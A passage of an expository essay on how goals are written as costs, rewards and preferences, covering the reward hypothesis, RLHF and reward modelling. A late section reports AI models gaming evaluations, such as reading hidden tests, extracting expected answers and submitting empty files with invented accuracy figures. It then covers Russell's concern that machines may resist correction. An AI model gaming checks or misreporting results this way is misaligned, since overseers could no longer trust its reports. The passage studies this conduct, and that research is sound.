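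They also argue that an agent using their version would explore as little as possible, but this depends on how one splits the formula. When the agent's inferences are exact, adding the information gain back to G leaves only the average of −ln p̃(o), so the agent is indifferent to information and behaves like a reward maximiser. It would still leave the worn dial alone if it looked only one step ahead.

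Millidge and colleagues instead propose minimising the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires. This produces the same information term without subtracting anything by hand, and adds a preference for states whose observations are hard to predict. But minimising that divergence is still a choice of objective, even if it is easier to motivate.

Friston's reply starts from physics rather than from the free energy of the present. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) argues that expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprise of a system's future internal and active states, if the system has a steady statistical pattern. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) derives expected free energy from constraints on the paths such a system takes. On this view, the information term is part of a description of what these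 systems already do, rather than an addition meant to make agents curious. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls expected free energy "a fairly universal objective function".

This answers the objection about stipulation only for systems that meet the conditions. Friston and Ao require that the probabilities of an agent's states stay constant over time, but a child's change as she grows up, learns a trade and moves to another country. Millidge and colleagues accept that a sound derivation may exist in continuous time, but note that arguments from a steady state replace the original problem with that of justifying another free energy as the objective. The different versions of G are also equivalent only under extra assumptions. For instance, one derivation in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) assumes that states produce observations in the same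 way in the agent's predictions and in its preferences.

Performance tests don't settle the matter either. Millidge's thesis compared an active inference agent with standard reinforcement learning programs on three simulated tasks. The agent did better at swinging up a jointed arm and, in the long run, at balancing a pole. But a simple policy-gradient program clearly beat it at landing a spacecraft, and Millidge could not identify why.

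### Somebody still supplies the prior

*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) shows that control, inference, thermodynamics and the training of image generators all involve minimising quantities like free energy, which in physics is energy minus temperature times entropy. In the worked example, b plays the role of the temperature. The paper also gives the general form of the result for the draughty room, in which a quadratic control cost equals a divergence between controlled and uncontrolled paths. Its account of optimal control assumes a reward function that assigns a value to each path, so the shared mathematics explains why a method from one field works in another, but not where an agent's goals come from.

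A designer who writes a goal as a probability chooses a default or a prior instead of a cost. With b = 1, the can-collecting robot's penalty of −3 for a flat battery means that a flat battery should be about twenty times less probable than an outcome with no reward. Deciding how improbable a flat battery should be is no easier than deciding how bad it is. The new form also doesn't connect the robot's goal to human values unless the designer chooses the probabilities with those values in mind.

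The final probabilities depend on the default as well as the reward. In the worked example, the reward multiplies the odds of the second option by 7.4, whatever they were before. If the option's default probability had been 0.001 instead of 0.1, the reward would have raised it only to 0.007. Developers of language models use the same penalty when they train on human preferences, usually with an earlier version of the model as the default. Text that the earlier version almost never writes therefore remains rare unless the reward for it is large.

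An observer can't separate an agent's default from its reward by behaviour alone. An agent that chooses the second option 45 per cent of the time may have a default of 0.1 and a reward of 1 for it. It may equally have no default preference and find the second option slightly worse, with a reward of −0.1. Levine uses this to simplify his equations, since any uneven default can become part of the reward. Someone trying to work out what an animal wants may therefore be unable to tell a strong habit from a weak preference.

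Probabilities are also used as forecasts, so it is easy to confuse what an agent predicts with what it prefers. If the robot used its preferred probability of a flat battery to predict its charge, it would underestimate the risk and run flat more often. Millidge and colleagues therefore recommend keeping an unbiased model for prediction alongside the biased one that expresses the goal.

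## Whether every goal can be written as one summed reward

Costs, rewards and preferred probabilities all assign a number to each outcome. McCulloch (1945), in *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets*, argued that an animal's aims may not fit on any such scale. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the opposite, that a single summed reward can express every goal. Later researchers have worked out fairly precisely which goals it can express.

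### Circular preferences in six neurons

McCulloch treated every purposeful activity as a closed loop that runs through the nervous system and back through the body or its surroundings. An animal chooses between two acts when the loop for one inhibits the loop for the other. If the loops are ranked, and each can inhibit all those below it, one can draw the whole network on a flat sheet without any connections crossing, and the animal's preferences fit on a scale.

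Suppose the animal prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of numbers can represent these preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's. McCulloch showed that a network of six neurons can have such preferences. Its loops inhibit each other in a circle, so drawing it on a flat sheet requires one crossing, while drawing it on the surface of a ring doughnut requires none. He called this arrangement a heterarchy, as opposed to a hierarchy.

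He wrote that research on aesthetics, economics and conditioned reflexes had found circular preferences under constant conditions, but cited none of it. He also thought that a single instance would rule out a common scale, which doesn't follow if choices are partly random. If an animal likes three foods equally and picks at random from each pair, its three choices have eight equally likely outcomes, two of which are circular. A quarter of such animals would therefore show a circular preference by chance, so an experimenter has to find the same circle repeatedly.

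A fairly sensible rule can give an animal consistently circular preferences. Suppose the animal compares two places by food, water and safety, and goes to whichever is better on most of these.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | A | B | C |
| Water | B | C | A |
| Safety | C | A | B |

A beats B on food and safety, B beats C on food and water, and C beats A on water and safety.

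Economists argue against circular preferences with the money pump. Someone who prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B can start with A and will pay a penny to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. They then have A again but are three pence poorer, and the trader can repeat the swaps.

The money pump argument shows that circular preferences can lose an agent money, not that they are impossible, so it doesn't refute McCulloch's claim about nervous systems. It also needs a trader who offers the swaps in the right order and a customer who doesn't look ahead. Animals rarely meet such traders, although an animal that kept walking from A to C to B and back would waste energy. The argument is better as advice to someone designing an agent than as evidence about how animals choose.

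### The reward hypothesis

Sutton's hypothesis covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". In the wording that Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, quote, one can think of these as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, and "scalar" means that it is a single number. This combines three premises, and most reinforcement learning adds a fourth:

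1. A goal ranks any two outcomes on one scale.
2. Positions on the scale are numbers, and when outcomes are uncertain, their average counts.
3. The number for a whole course of events is the sum of the numbers for its steps.
4. The number for a step depends only on the current state and action.

Researchers call a reward that satisfies the fourth premise a Markov reward.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup made the stronger proposal that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to learn to recognise dirty plates, remember where things are and encourage children to make less mess.

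Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the plates, the pets and the children. This is a good argument against cleanliness as a reward, but it doesn't refute the claim about abilities, because a destructive robot would need to see and plan too. The reward hypothesis instead concerns whether any reward could express what the family actually wants.

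### Five axioms

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They ask what conditions this preference must meet for a Markov reward to express it. The first four of their five axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work in the 1940s.

| Axiom | Requirement | A goal that breaks it |
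|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Justice and mercy, if neither is better and they aren't equal |
| Transitivity | An agent that prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C | McCulloch's circle |
| Independence | An agent that prefers an apple to a banana still does so if a coin toss may replace either with chocolate | A limit on average risk |
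| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any chance of a death, whatever the gain |
| Temporal indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step | Wanting a different meal from the last one |

If the first four hold, each history can be given a number u such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average u. The numbers come from continuity. Suppose someone likes apples best and chocolate least, and finds a banana exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of an apple and a 30 per cent chance of chocolate. If u is 1 for the apple and 0 for the chocolate, it is 0.7 for the banana. Only the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

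These four axioms already give a kind of reward, the amount by which each step raises u, and these rewards add up to u. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so calculating it requires a complete memory of the past.

The fifth axiom removes that dependence. Let t be a single step and tA the history in which A follows t. In terms of u, the axiom requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

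u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

If γ(t) is 1, for example, an agent with equal chances of A and B doesn't mind which of them has to wait for the extra step. Now let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and set its u to zero. The equation becomes

u(tA) = u(t) + γ(t) u(A)

This is the sum from Bellman's equation, with u(t) as the reward for the step and γ(t) as the discount factor. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can express a preference exactly when the preference satisfies all five axioms. The preference determines the discount factor, which may differ from step to step.

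Psychologists have found many cases in which people violate the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour that results from pursuing it, so someone who chooses inconsistently may still have a consistent goal. This reply makes sense for an engineer who can revise a specification, but it is harder to apply to McCulloch's animal, which has no specification apart from its choices.

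### Soup and curry

The requirement on time rules out some ordinary goals. Suppose a person chooses between soup and curry at lunch and dinner every day. They like soup then curry as much as curry then soup, but dislike having the same dish twice. There are two states, lunch and dinner, and two actions, soup and curry. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that, in a case like this, no Markov reward makes the two policies that vary the dish, and no others, optimal.

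The proof needs only addition. Let L(soup) be the reward for soup at lunch, D(soup) the reward for soup at dinner, and so on.

| Lunch | Dinner | Total for the day |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | Curry | L(soup) + D(curry) |
| Curry | Soup | L(curry) + D(soup) |
| Soup | Soup | L(soup) + D(soup) |
| Curry | Curry | L(curry) + D(curry) |

The two varied days have the same combined reward as the two repetitive days, because each pair contains all four rewards once. If both varied days have the highest possible total, M, the repetitive days add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both equal M, and every policy is optimal. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies both dinner rewards by the same factor. Even if the varied days can differ in value, they can't both be worth more than either repetitive day, because the two sums would then be unequal.

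A designer could reward just one of the varied days, with a point for soup at lunch and a point for curry at dinner. This works unless the canteen runs out of soup at lunchtime, in which case the agent will eat curry twice.

To see how common such cases are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no Markov reward that made exactly those policies optimal. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose their goals at random, so these figures are weak evidence of how often designers will meet the problem. More practically, the paper gives a fast procedure that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

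### Memory as a repair

The soup problem is solved if the state at dinner includes what the person had for lunch. The reward can then be 1 for soup after curry or curry after soup, and 0 otherwise.

The same repair works for some attitudes to risk. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent gets a first reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1. An agent that subtracts more than two points from the average total per unit of variance should choose the opposite, which it can do only if its state includes the first reward.

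Remembering a whole history can take many states. Recording which of two dishes an agent ate at each of 20 meals takes about a million, and a learner that treats every state separately has to gain experience of each one. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning. Sometimes a summary of the history is enough. An agent that aims to eat each dish equally often only needs to track the difference between the two counts, which has at most 41 possible values over 20 meals.

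The hypothesis also becomes less useful if the state may contain the entire history. The fourth premise then excludes nothing, and a reward exists for every goal that satisfies the first four axioms. But to write that reward down, the designer would already have to know how good every possible history is.

### Patience and procrastination

Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and economist, wrote in 1928 that valuing later enjoyments less than earlier ones was ethically indefensible. With a yearly discount factor of 0.97, one death today counts as much as 21 deaths a century from now. But in 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that any preference over endless futures that meets a few plausible conditions must include some impatience.

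An agent can avoid discounting if it doesn't have to rank every pair of futures. Bowling and colleagues let it prefer one plan to another if the first plan's total reward eventually becomes larger and stays larger. The agent then prefers a reward of 1 at every step to a reward of 1 at every second step, even though both sums are infinite. If the two totals keep overtaking each other forever, neither plan ranks above the other.

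A different problem arises when one agent has two aims with different discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who can either work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The person values each plan by adding the two discounted sums.

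| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the same table applies, so the person puts off work again and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

An extra day halves the importance of later play but reduces that of later work by only a tenth. No single γ can match both rates, so the combined preference breaks the fifth axiom even though each aim satisfies it. Pitis proves a general version of this result. Suppose a combined preference satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, ranks plans consistently as time passes, and ranks two options equally whenever every separate aim does. If the reward depends only on the original state and action,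 such a preference can exist only when the aims' discount factors are equal. The same problem arises for a household robot that serves two people who differ in patience.

Memory again solves the problem, and the agent needs to remember only one extra number for each aim. After the first day, it multiplies the weight on play by 0.5 and the weight on work by 0.9. With these weights, working from now on is worth 2.70 and playing for one more day is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

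This creates a new problem, because the agent keeps following the preferences it had on the first day. After ten days, play has about 0.3 per cent of its original weight relative to work, so the agent will never play again. Pitis sees no good reason for an agent to be bound for ever by its earlier preferences, and suggests moving the weights part of the way back to its present preferences at each step. In one simulation, the agent gradually came to value play once every ten days. With nine-tenths of the old weights kept at each step, it played once, worked for 14 days and then played every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this was worth 3.105, close to the maximum of 3.2.

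### A list of rewards instead of one

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues, in reply to *Reward is enough*, that an agent should receive a list of rewards, one for each aim. Silver and his co-authors had said in *Reward is enough* that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of aims. Vamplew and colleagues answer that some good compromises between aims don't get the highest weighted total under any choice of weights.

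Suppose a self-driving taxi has three driving styles. One scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, another scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 and 4. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two scores, with weights that add up to 1, the compromise gets 4 and at least one of the extreme styles gets 5 or more, whatever the weights. An owner who wants neither aim neglected may still prefer the compromise. The taxi could alternate between the extremes and average 5 on both aims, which beats the compromise's 4, but half of the passengers would have a dangerous ride.

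The lower of the two scores is a single number that captures the owner's preference, since it ranks the compromise highest. But if the scores build up over a journey, the lower of the two totals isn't a sum of separate rewards for each step, so the third premise is the one that fails.

Strict priorities are another case. An owner might want the taxi to avoid collisions first and to save time only when safety is equal. If collisions come in whole numbers and a trip can save at most 100 minutes, a penalty of 101 per collision ranks all certain outcomes correctly. It fails under risk, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision adds only 0.101 to the expected penalty, and the taxi will accept that to save a minute. A strict priority breaks the continuity axiom. But an owner who really held one would never let the taxi drive, since every trip carries some risk of collision, so the penalty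 may be closer to what most owners want.

With a list of rewards, a designer can also describe the soup and curry goal. One reward counts bowls of soup, another counts plates of curry, and a day is acceptable if both counts are at least 1. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), Miura proves that for any set of policies that don't involve chance, some list of Markov rewards characterises that set.

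An agent that receives a list of separate rewards still needs a rule for combining them to choose an action. The advantage is that the rule can change later. If a self-driving taxi has learned separately how each driving style affects safety and speed, it can adapt almost at once when its owner changes the priorities, while a taxi trained only on the weighted sum has to learn again.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that animals can't merge pain and hunger into one signal, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. This argument is less convincing, because the urgency of each need can be part of the state. There is also a counterexample in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, which treats hunger and thirst together as a single distance from the body's set points.

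### Three dogmas and evolution

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that the reward hypothesis is one of three assumptions that have shaped the field too much. Another is the focus on environments. Researchers have a standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but none of an agent. The third is that learning means finding a solution and then stopping. A backgammon program can stop learning because the rules never change, but a household robot has to keep adapting as people move the furniture. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan would drop the assumptions about environments and learning but keep reward as one way of describing goals, as long as designers know which axioms they are accepting.

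They are particularly doubtful about completeness. This axiom allows a person to be indifferent between two options, but not to leave them unranked. Suppose somebody can't decide between a career in law and one in music. If they valued the two equally, an extra £100 a year for law would make it the better choice, but many people would still be undecided. A reward can represent a tie, but not indecision that persists after a small improvement to one option. One can reply that the person will eventually choose and so reveal a ranking, but the choice may only show that they had to do something. A designer who writes a reward therefore has to rank options that the people concerned may not have ranked.

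Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, extend the critique to evolution. They argue that adaptation includes a search for novelty that has no target. Organisms change their surroundings and find new ways to live, and they only have to do well enough to survive and reproduce. This standard is close to that of Ashby's homeostat, which kept any setting that held its variables within limits.

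Hamidi and Deacon argue that completeness fails because there is no fact about whether grass or grasshoppers are better. That may be true, but the axiom is about the preferences of a single agent, not the relative merits of species. To connect the two, they draw on the hypothesis that patterns of activity compete and reproduce inside a brain, much as organisms do.

They have a better argument about independence. They accept that a single reward can cover several needs, but say that survival sets limits rather than amounts to maximise. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its average risk of death at or below 10 per cent.

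| Place | Food | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 10 | 16% |
| Wood | 4 | 8% |
| Burrow | 0 | 0% |

The meadow is over the limit, so the animal prefers the wood. Now suppose that, whichever it chooses, a coin toss decides whether it goes there or stays in the burrow. The meadow then offers an average of 5 units of food at a risk of 8 per cent, and the wood offers 2 units at 4 per cent. Both are within the limit, so the animal's preference switches to the meadow. Its best plan is to visit the meadow with a probability of 62.5 per cent and otherwise stay in the burrow, for an average of 6.25 units of food. No reward can make this mixture score higher than both the meadow and the burrow. With a penalty of 0.625 for each percentage point of risk, for instance, the meadow and the burrow both score zero, and so does every mixture of them.

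The reversal depends on averaging the risk before the coin lands. If the coin then lands on the side for the meadow, the animal faces a risk of 16 per cent, which is over its limit, and it would do better to go to the wood. A limit on average risk is therefore an odd goal for a single animal, though it makes more sense for a fleet. An operator with 1,000 robots who can accept losing 100 of them should send 625 to the meadow and keep the rest at base, but no reward that each robot maximises separately will make that split better than every other.

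## Human preferences as the reward of language models

Even when a single summed reward can express a goal, someone still has to define that reward. This is easy for a thermostat. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives it a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Nobody has such a rule for what a language model should write to someone panicking about a presentation. So developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model's output serves as the language model's reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

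### The controller and its plant

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe this as a control problem, which in simplified form looks like this:

| Control problem | Language model |
|---|---|
| State | The text so far |
| Action | The next token |
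| Dynamics | Add the token to the text |
| Controller | The network |
| Reward | One score, when the answer ends |
| Discount factor | 1 |

Strictly speaking, they treat the text as an observation of a larger state. This makes sense because a reader's opinion of an answer also depends on things that are not in the text.

The plant is very simple, and the designer doesn't need a model of it. The reward is harder to work with, because a 300-token answer gets a single number that doesn't show which tokens raised or lowered it. Lambert describes the usual set-up as a single step in which the whole answer is the action. The next prompt comes from a list and doesn't depend on what the model wrote.

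This makes Bellman's equation of little use. It also limits the reward to what a rater can judge from the answer itself. If an answer pleases its reader but leads to a bad decision a week later, the decision has no effect on the training.

### From comparisons to a score

Later language models followed the training procedure of OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Its developers first trained a language model on roughly 10,000 example answers, so that it would respond to requests instead of just continuing the text. They then trained a reward model on people's judgements of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to raise the reward model's scores for the language model's answers.

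To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change it.

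The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a new last layer that outputs one number. For each pair, training reduces the loss

ln[1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))]

If both answers score 0, the loss is 0.69. Raising the chosen answer's score to 1 lowers it to 0.31. (Lambert and colleagues print the two scores the other way round, which would teach the network to prefer rejected answers.)

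In the last stage, the language model is trained to maximise its expected score from the reward model minus the divergence penalty described earlier. The earlier model is the default, and β (beta) sets how heavily departures from it are penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model optimised too far for a high score starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

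The size of β also determines how often the model gives the majority's preferred answer when raters disagree. Suppose the earlier model writes A and B equally often, and 60 per cent of raters prefer A, which corresponds to a score 0.41 higher than B's. With β = 1, the best policy also writes A 60 per cent of the time, but with β = 0.1 it writes A 98 per cent of the time.

### Sixty against forty

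The figure of 0.41 hides an assumption. If raters compare A and B 100 times and choose A 60 times, the total loss is smallest when

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41

The result is the same whether 60 people are certain that A is better and 40 are certain that B is, or all 100 are unsure and lean slightly towards A. Suppose A is a gentle reply to the panicking speaker and B is a blunt one. If people firmly disagree, the developer could let users choose a style, but if everyone is unsure, it hardly matters which reply the model gives.

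Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases. People with firm views would repeat every choice, while people who each choose A with a probability of 0.6 would repeat only 52 per cent of their choices on average. But the loss depends only on how many times each option was chosen, so it is the same in both cases.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the conditions under which the Bradley-Terry formula describes randomly chosen raters. If each rater judges an answer by its underlying quality plus a personal bias, the biases must follow one particular distribution, which is the same for every prompt and every pair of answers. That is hard to believe, since people disagree much more about abortion than about arithmetic.

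Rewards learned from comparisons also don't reflect how strongly people feel. If 60 people find a joke slightly funnier than a plain answer and 40 find it deeply hurtful, the joke's reward is still 0.41 higher. Some reward models learn from ratings instead. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) trains such models by minimising the squared error against scores from 1 to 5. An answer that half the raters score 1 and half score 5 then gets a 3, the same as one that everybody finds mediocre.

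With more than two answers, Bradley-Terry training acts as a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, the training combines their views by Borda count, in which each rater gives an answer one point for every answer they rank below it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that the match is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them.

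Suppose 100 raters rank three answers:

| Raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | B | C |
| 40 | B | C | A |

A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the fitted scores put B ahead of A by 0.31, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer A to B. Without C, A would lead by 0.41. The order of A and B therefore depends on whether the developers included C, which nobody ranks first. B may well be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But ranking B above A is a decision about whose wishes count, and here it follows from the choice of loss function.

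### Costs, rewards and preferences

Lambert and colleagues argue that the method conflates costs, rewards and preferences, which have different histories. Control engineers developed costs for problems with a clear goal, such as minimising energy use. Rewards come from the study of animal behaviour, and some reinforcement learning researchers liken them to signals that evolved in animals because they aided reproduction. The concept of preferences comes from philosophy and economics. A cost or reward function returns the same number whenever the state and action are the same, but a person's preferences shift with time, context and even how the options are displayed on a screen.

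They list ten premises that developers rely on when they treat preferences as a reward. Four are explicit in the theory and six are habits of practice. They wrote about human comparisons. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which has since become common, takes its reward from a program that checks each answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests.

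According to Lambert, the open model Tülu 3 used automatic checks on about 10,000 prompts, after training on about a million preference pairs. DeepSeek R1 used them in its large-scale reinforcement learning, then combined them with preference reward models in a final stage. Some developers in 2026 train separate specialists with extensive reinforcement learning and merge them into one model. Human preferences are now one source of reward among several, so the ten premises need checking for both kinds:

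| Premise | Human comparisons | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| People have preferences and goals | Needed | Needed to choose the tasks |
| All of them can be measured | Doubtful | Not needed if a test simply passes or fails |
| A higher score means better behaviour | Up to a point | As far as the check is right |
| An optimal solution exists | For the score, perhaps not for what people want | Yes, if the problem has a correct answer |
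| Finite data are enough to reach it | Unproven | Plausible for narrow tasks |
| Shifting preferences do no harm | Doubtful | Mostly true, because sums keep their answers |
| Comparing pairs is a suitable basis for human values | Doubtful | Not used |
| One model can represent many users | Only through a voting rule | Not used |
| Only the collected data carry preferences | False | False |
| Training draws on all preferences evenly | False | False |

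Developers use automatic checks where answers are right or wrong, which avoids most of the difficulties with preferences. The checks are an improvement for mathematics and code, but they don't help the panicking speaker.

The last two premises fail for both kinds of reward. A reward model starts as a language model and can inherit that model's prejudices, such as the anti-Muslim bias that Lambert and colleagues mention. With automatic checks, developers' preferences enter through the tasks and tests they choose. If the tests check only a program's output, unreadable code gets the same reward as clear code. Training is also uneven because, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out, how much it boosts an answer depends on the earlier model as well as on the raters. With automatic checks, a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from on that problem.

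The third premise matters most for what a trained model does. Lambert and colleagues cite agreement of roughly 60 to 75 per cent between reward models and people, so many bad answers could still get high scores. Automatic checks may not do much better, because they have loopholes of their own.

### Higher scores without better work

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task. A recent case shows how much this can distort a measurement. The research organisation METR (2026) estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. Its June post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives three estimates:

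| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other evidence that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

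METR had to decide case by case what counted as cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the written task. For example, if a function should return 4, the altered test passes only if it returns 5. They told the models to follow the written task, so a model could pass only by breaking its instructions.

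GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the altered tasks that involved repairing real software, and 54 per cent in a version where two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained puzzles with one altered test, it passed only 2.9 per cent. Some models passed contradictory tests by creating an object that compares as equal to anything.

These rates depend heavily on the instructions. In the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92 per cent of cases under a loose prompt and in 1 per cent when instructed to stop and report faulty tests. In the software repairs, an option to give up and call for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Part of the cheating may therefore come from uncertainty about which instruction takes priority. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated the cheating, but the models then did worse on the ordinary tasks.

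The evidence so far does not show that training on rewards causes models to exploit loopholes, but *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) offers some evidence that it does. It compares two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one trained mainly on example answers exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases, while R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning from the start, did so in 13.9 per cent. In one task, R1-Zero read the checking program, found that the program never opened the submitted model, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, which may explain some of the gap.

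In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 programming tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds, varying only the reward. One reward came from the benchmark's original tests, about three per task, and the other from about 105 different tests per task. The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. About 48 per cent of the programs that passed the weaker tests but failed the larger set had real errors, while the rest failed because of problems with the tests.

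Yet on new tasks the two versions' final scores differed by only 0.2 points. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training seems to have selected existing mistakes rather than taught the model new ones. Zhang makes no claims about larger models or longer training.

Vaguer checks can do more damage. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards from a language model that marks answers against a list of criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the marker, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. A stronger marker reduced the problem but didn't end it.

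The initial share of faulty answers may explain some of these differences. In simple simulations, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that correctness and the checker's score rose together when the initial hacked share was 10 per cent. At 30 per cent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell throughout.

### An objective supplied from outside

Better tests would fix some of these cases, but Stuart Russell thinks the whole approach is flawed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he calls it the "standard model", in which people supply an objective and a machine optimises it. He finds the same model in control theory, statistics and economics. It works for chess, but people can seldom state their real-world objectives completely and correctly. A capable machine with a fixed objective may also act against anyone who tries to interfere. Russell's present-day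 example is software that selects content to maximise clicks and learns to make its users more predictable.

He proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. These machines start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot's plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the owner knows whether the plan is good and can stop a bad one, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 6 on average, since a stopped plan is worth 0. Testing the worn dial was worthwhile for the same reason, except that here the unknown is the objective instead of the plant. The advantage of waiting disappears if the owner decides wrongly 40 per cent of the time.

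Defenders of the standard model can reply that designers can inspect and correct an explicit objective. Control engineers have long done this, adjusting the weights in the objective until the plant behaves well. The reply holds if someone notices the fault before it does serious harm and the machine doesn't resist the correction, but Russell doubts that these conditions hold for very capable machines.

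His own design also requires the robot to start with assumptions about how behaviour relates to preferences, because it can't learn them from behaviour alone. He leaves open how a machine should weigh one person's preferences against another's, and how to stop it from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Training from human feedback partly matches his design, because the reward model learns from people. But the language model then usually maximises the learned score as if it were certain to be correct.

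*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) argues that designers make moral choices when they decide which actions to consider and which constraints to impose, as well as when they choose the objective. A city could have bus companies maximise profit while guaranteeing some service to poor districts, or have a public agency maximise access within a budget. Both arrangements account for money and access, but a company that maximises profit has no reason to provide more than the minimum service. The paper also warns against using "optimal" as a justification, because a suitable objective can make any decision optimal, as the cost (u + 0.5x)² did for the thermostat.

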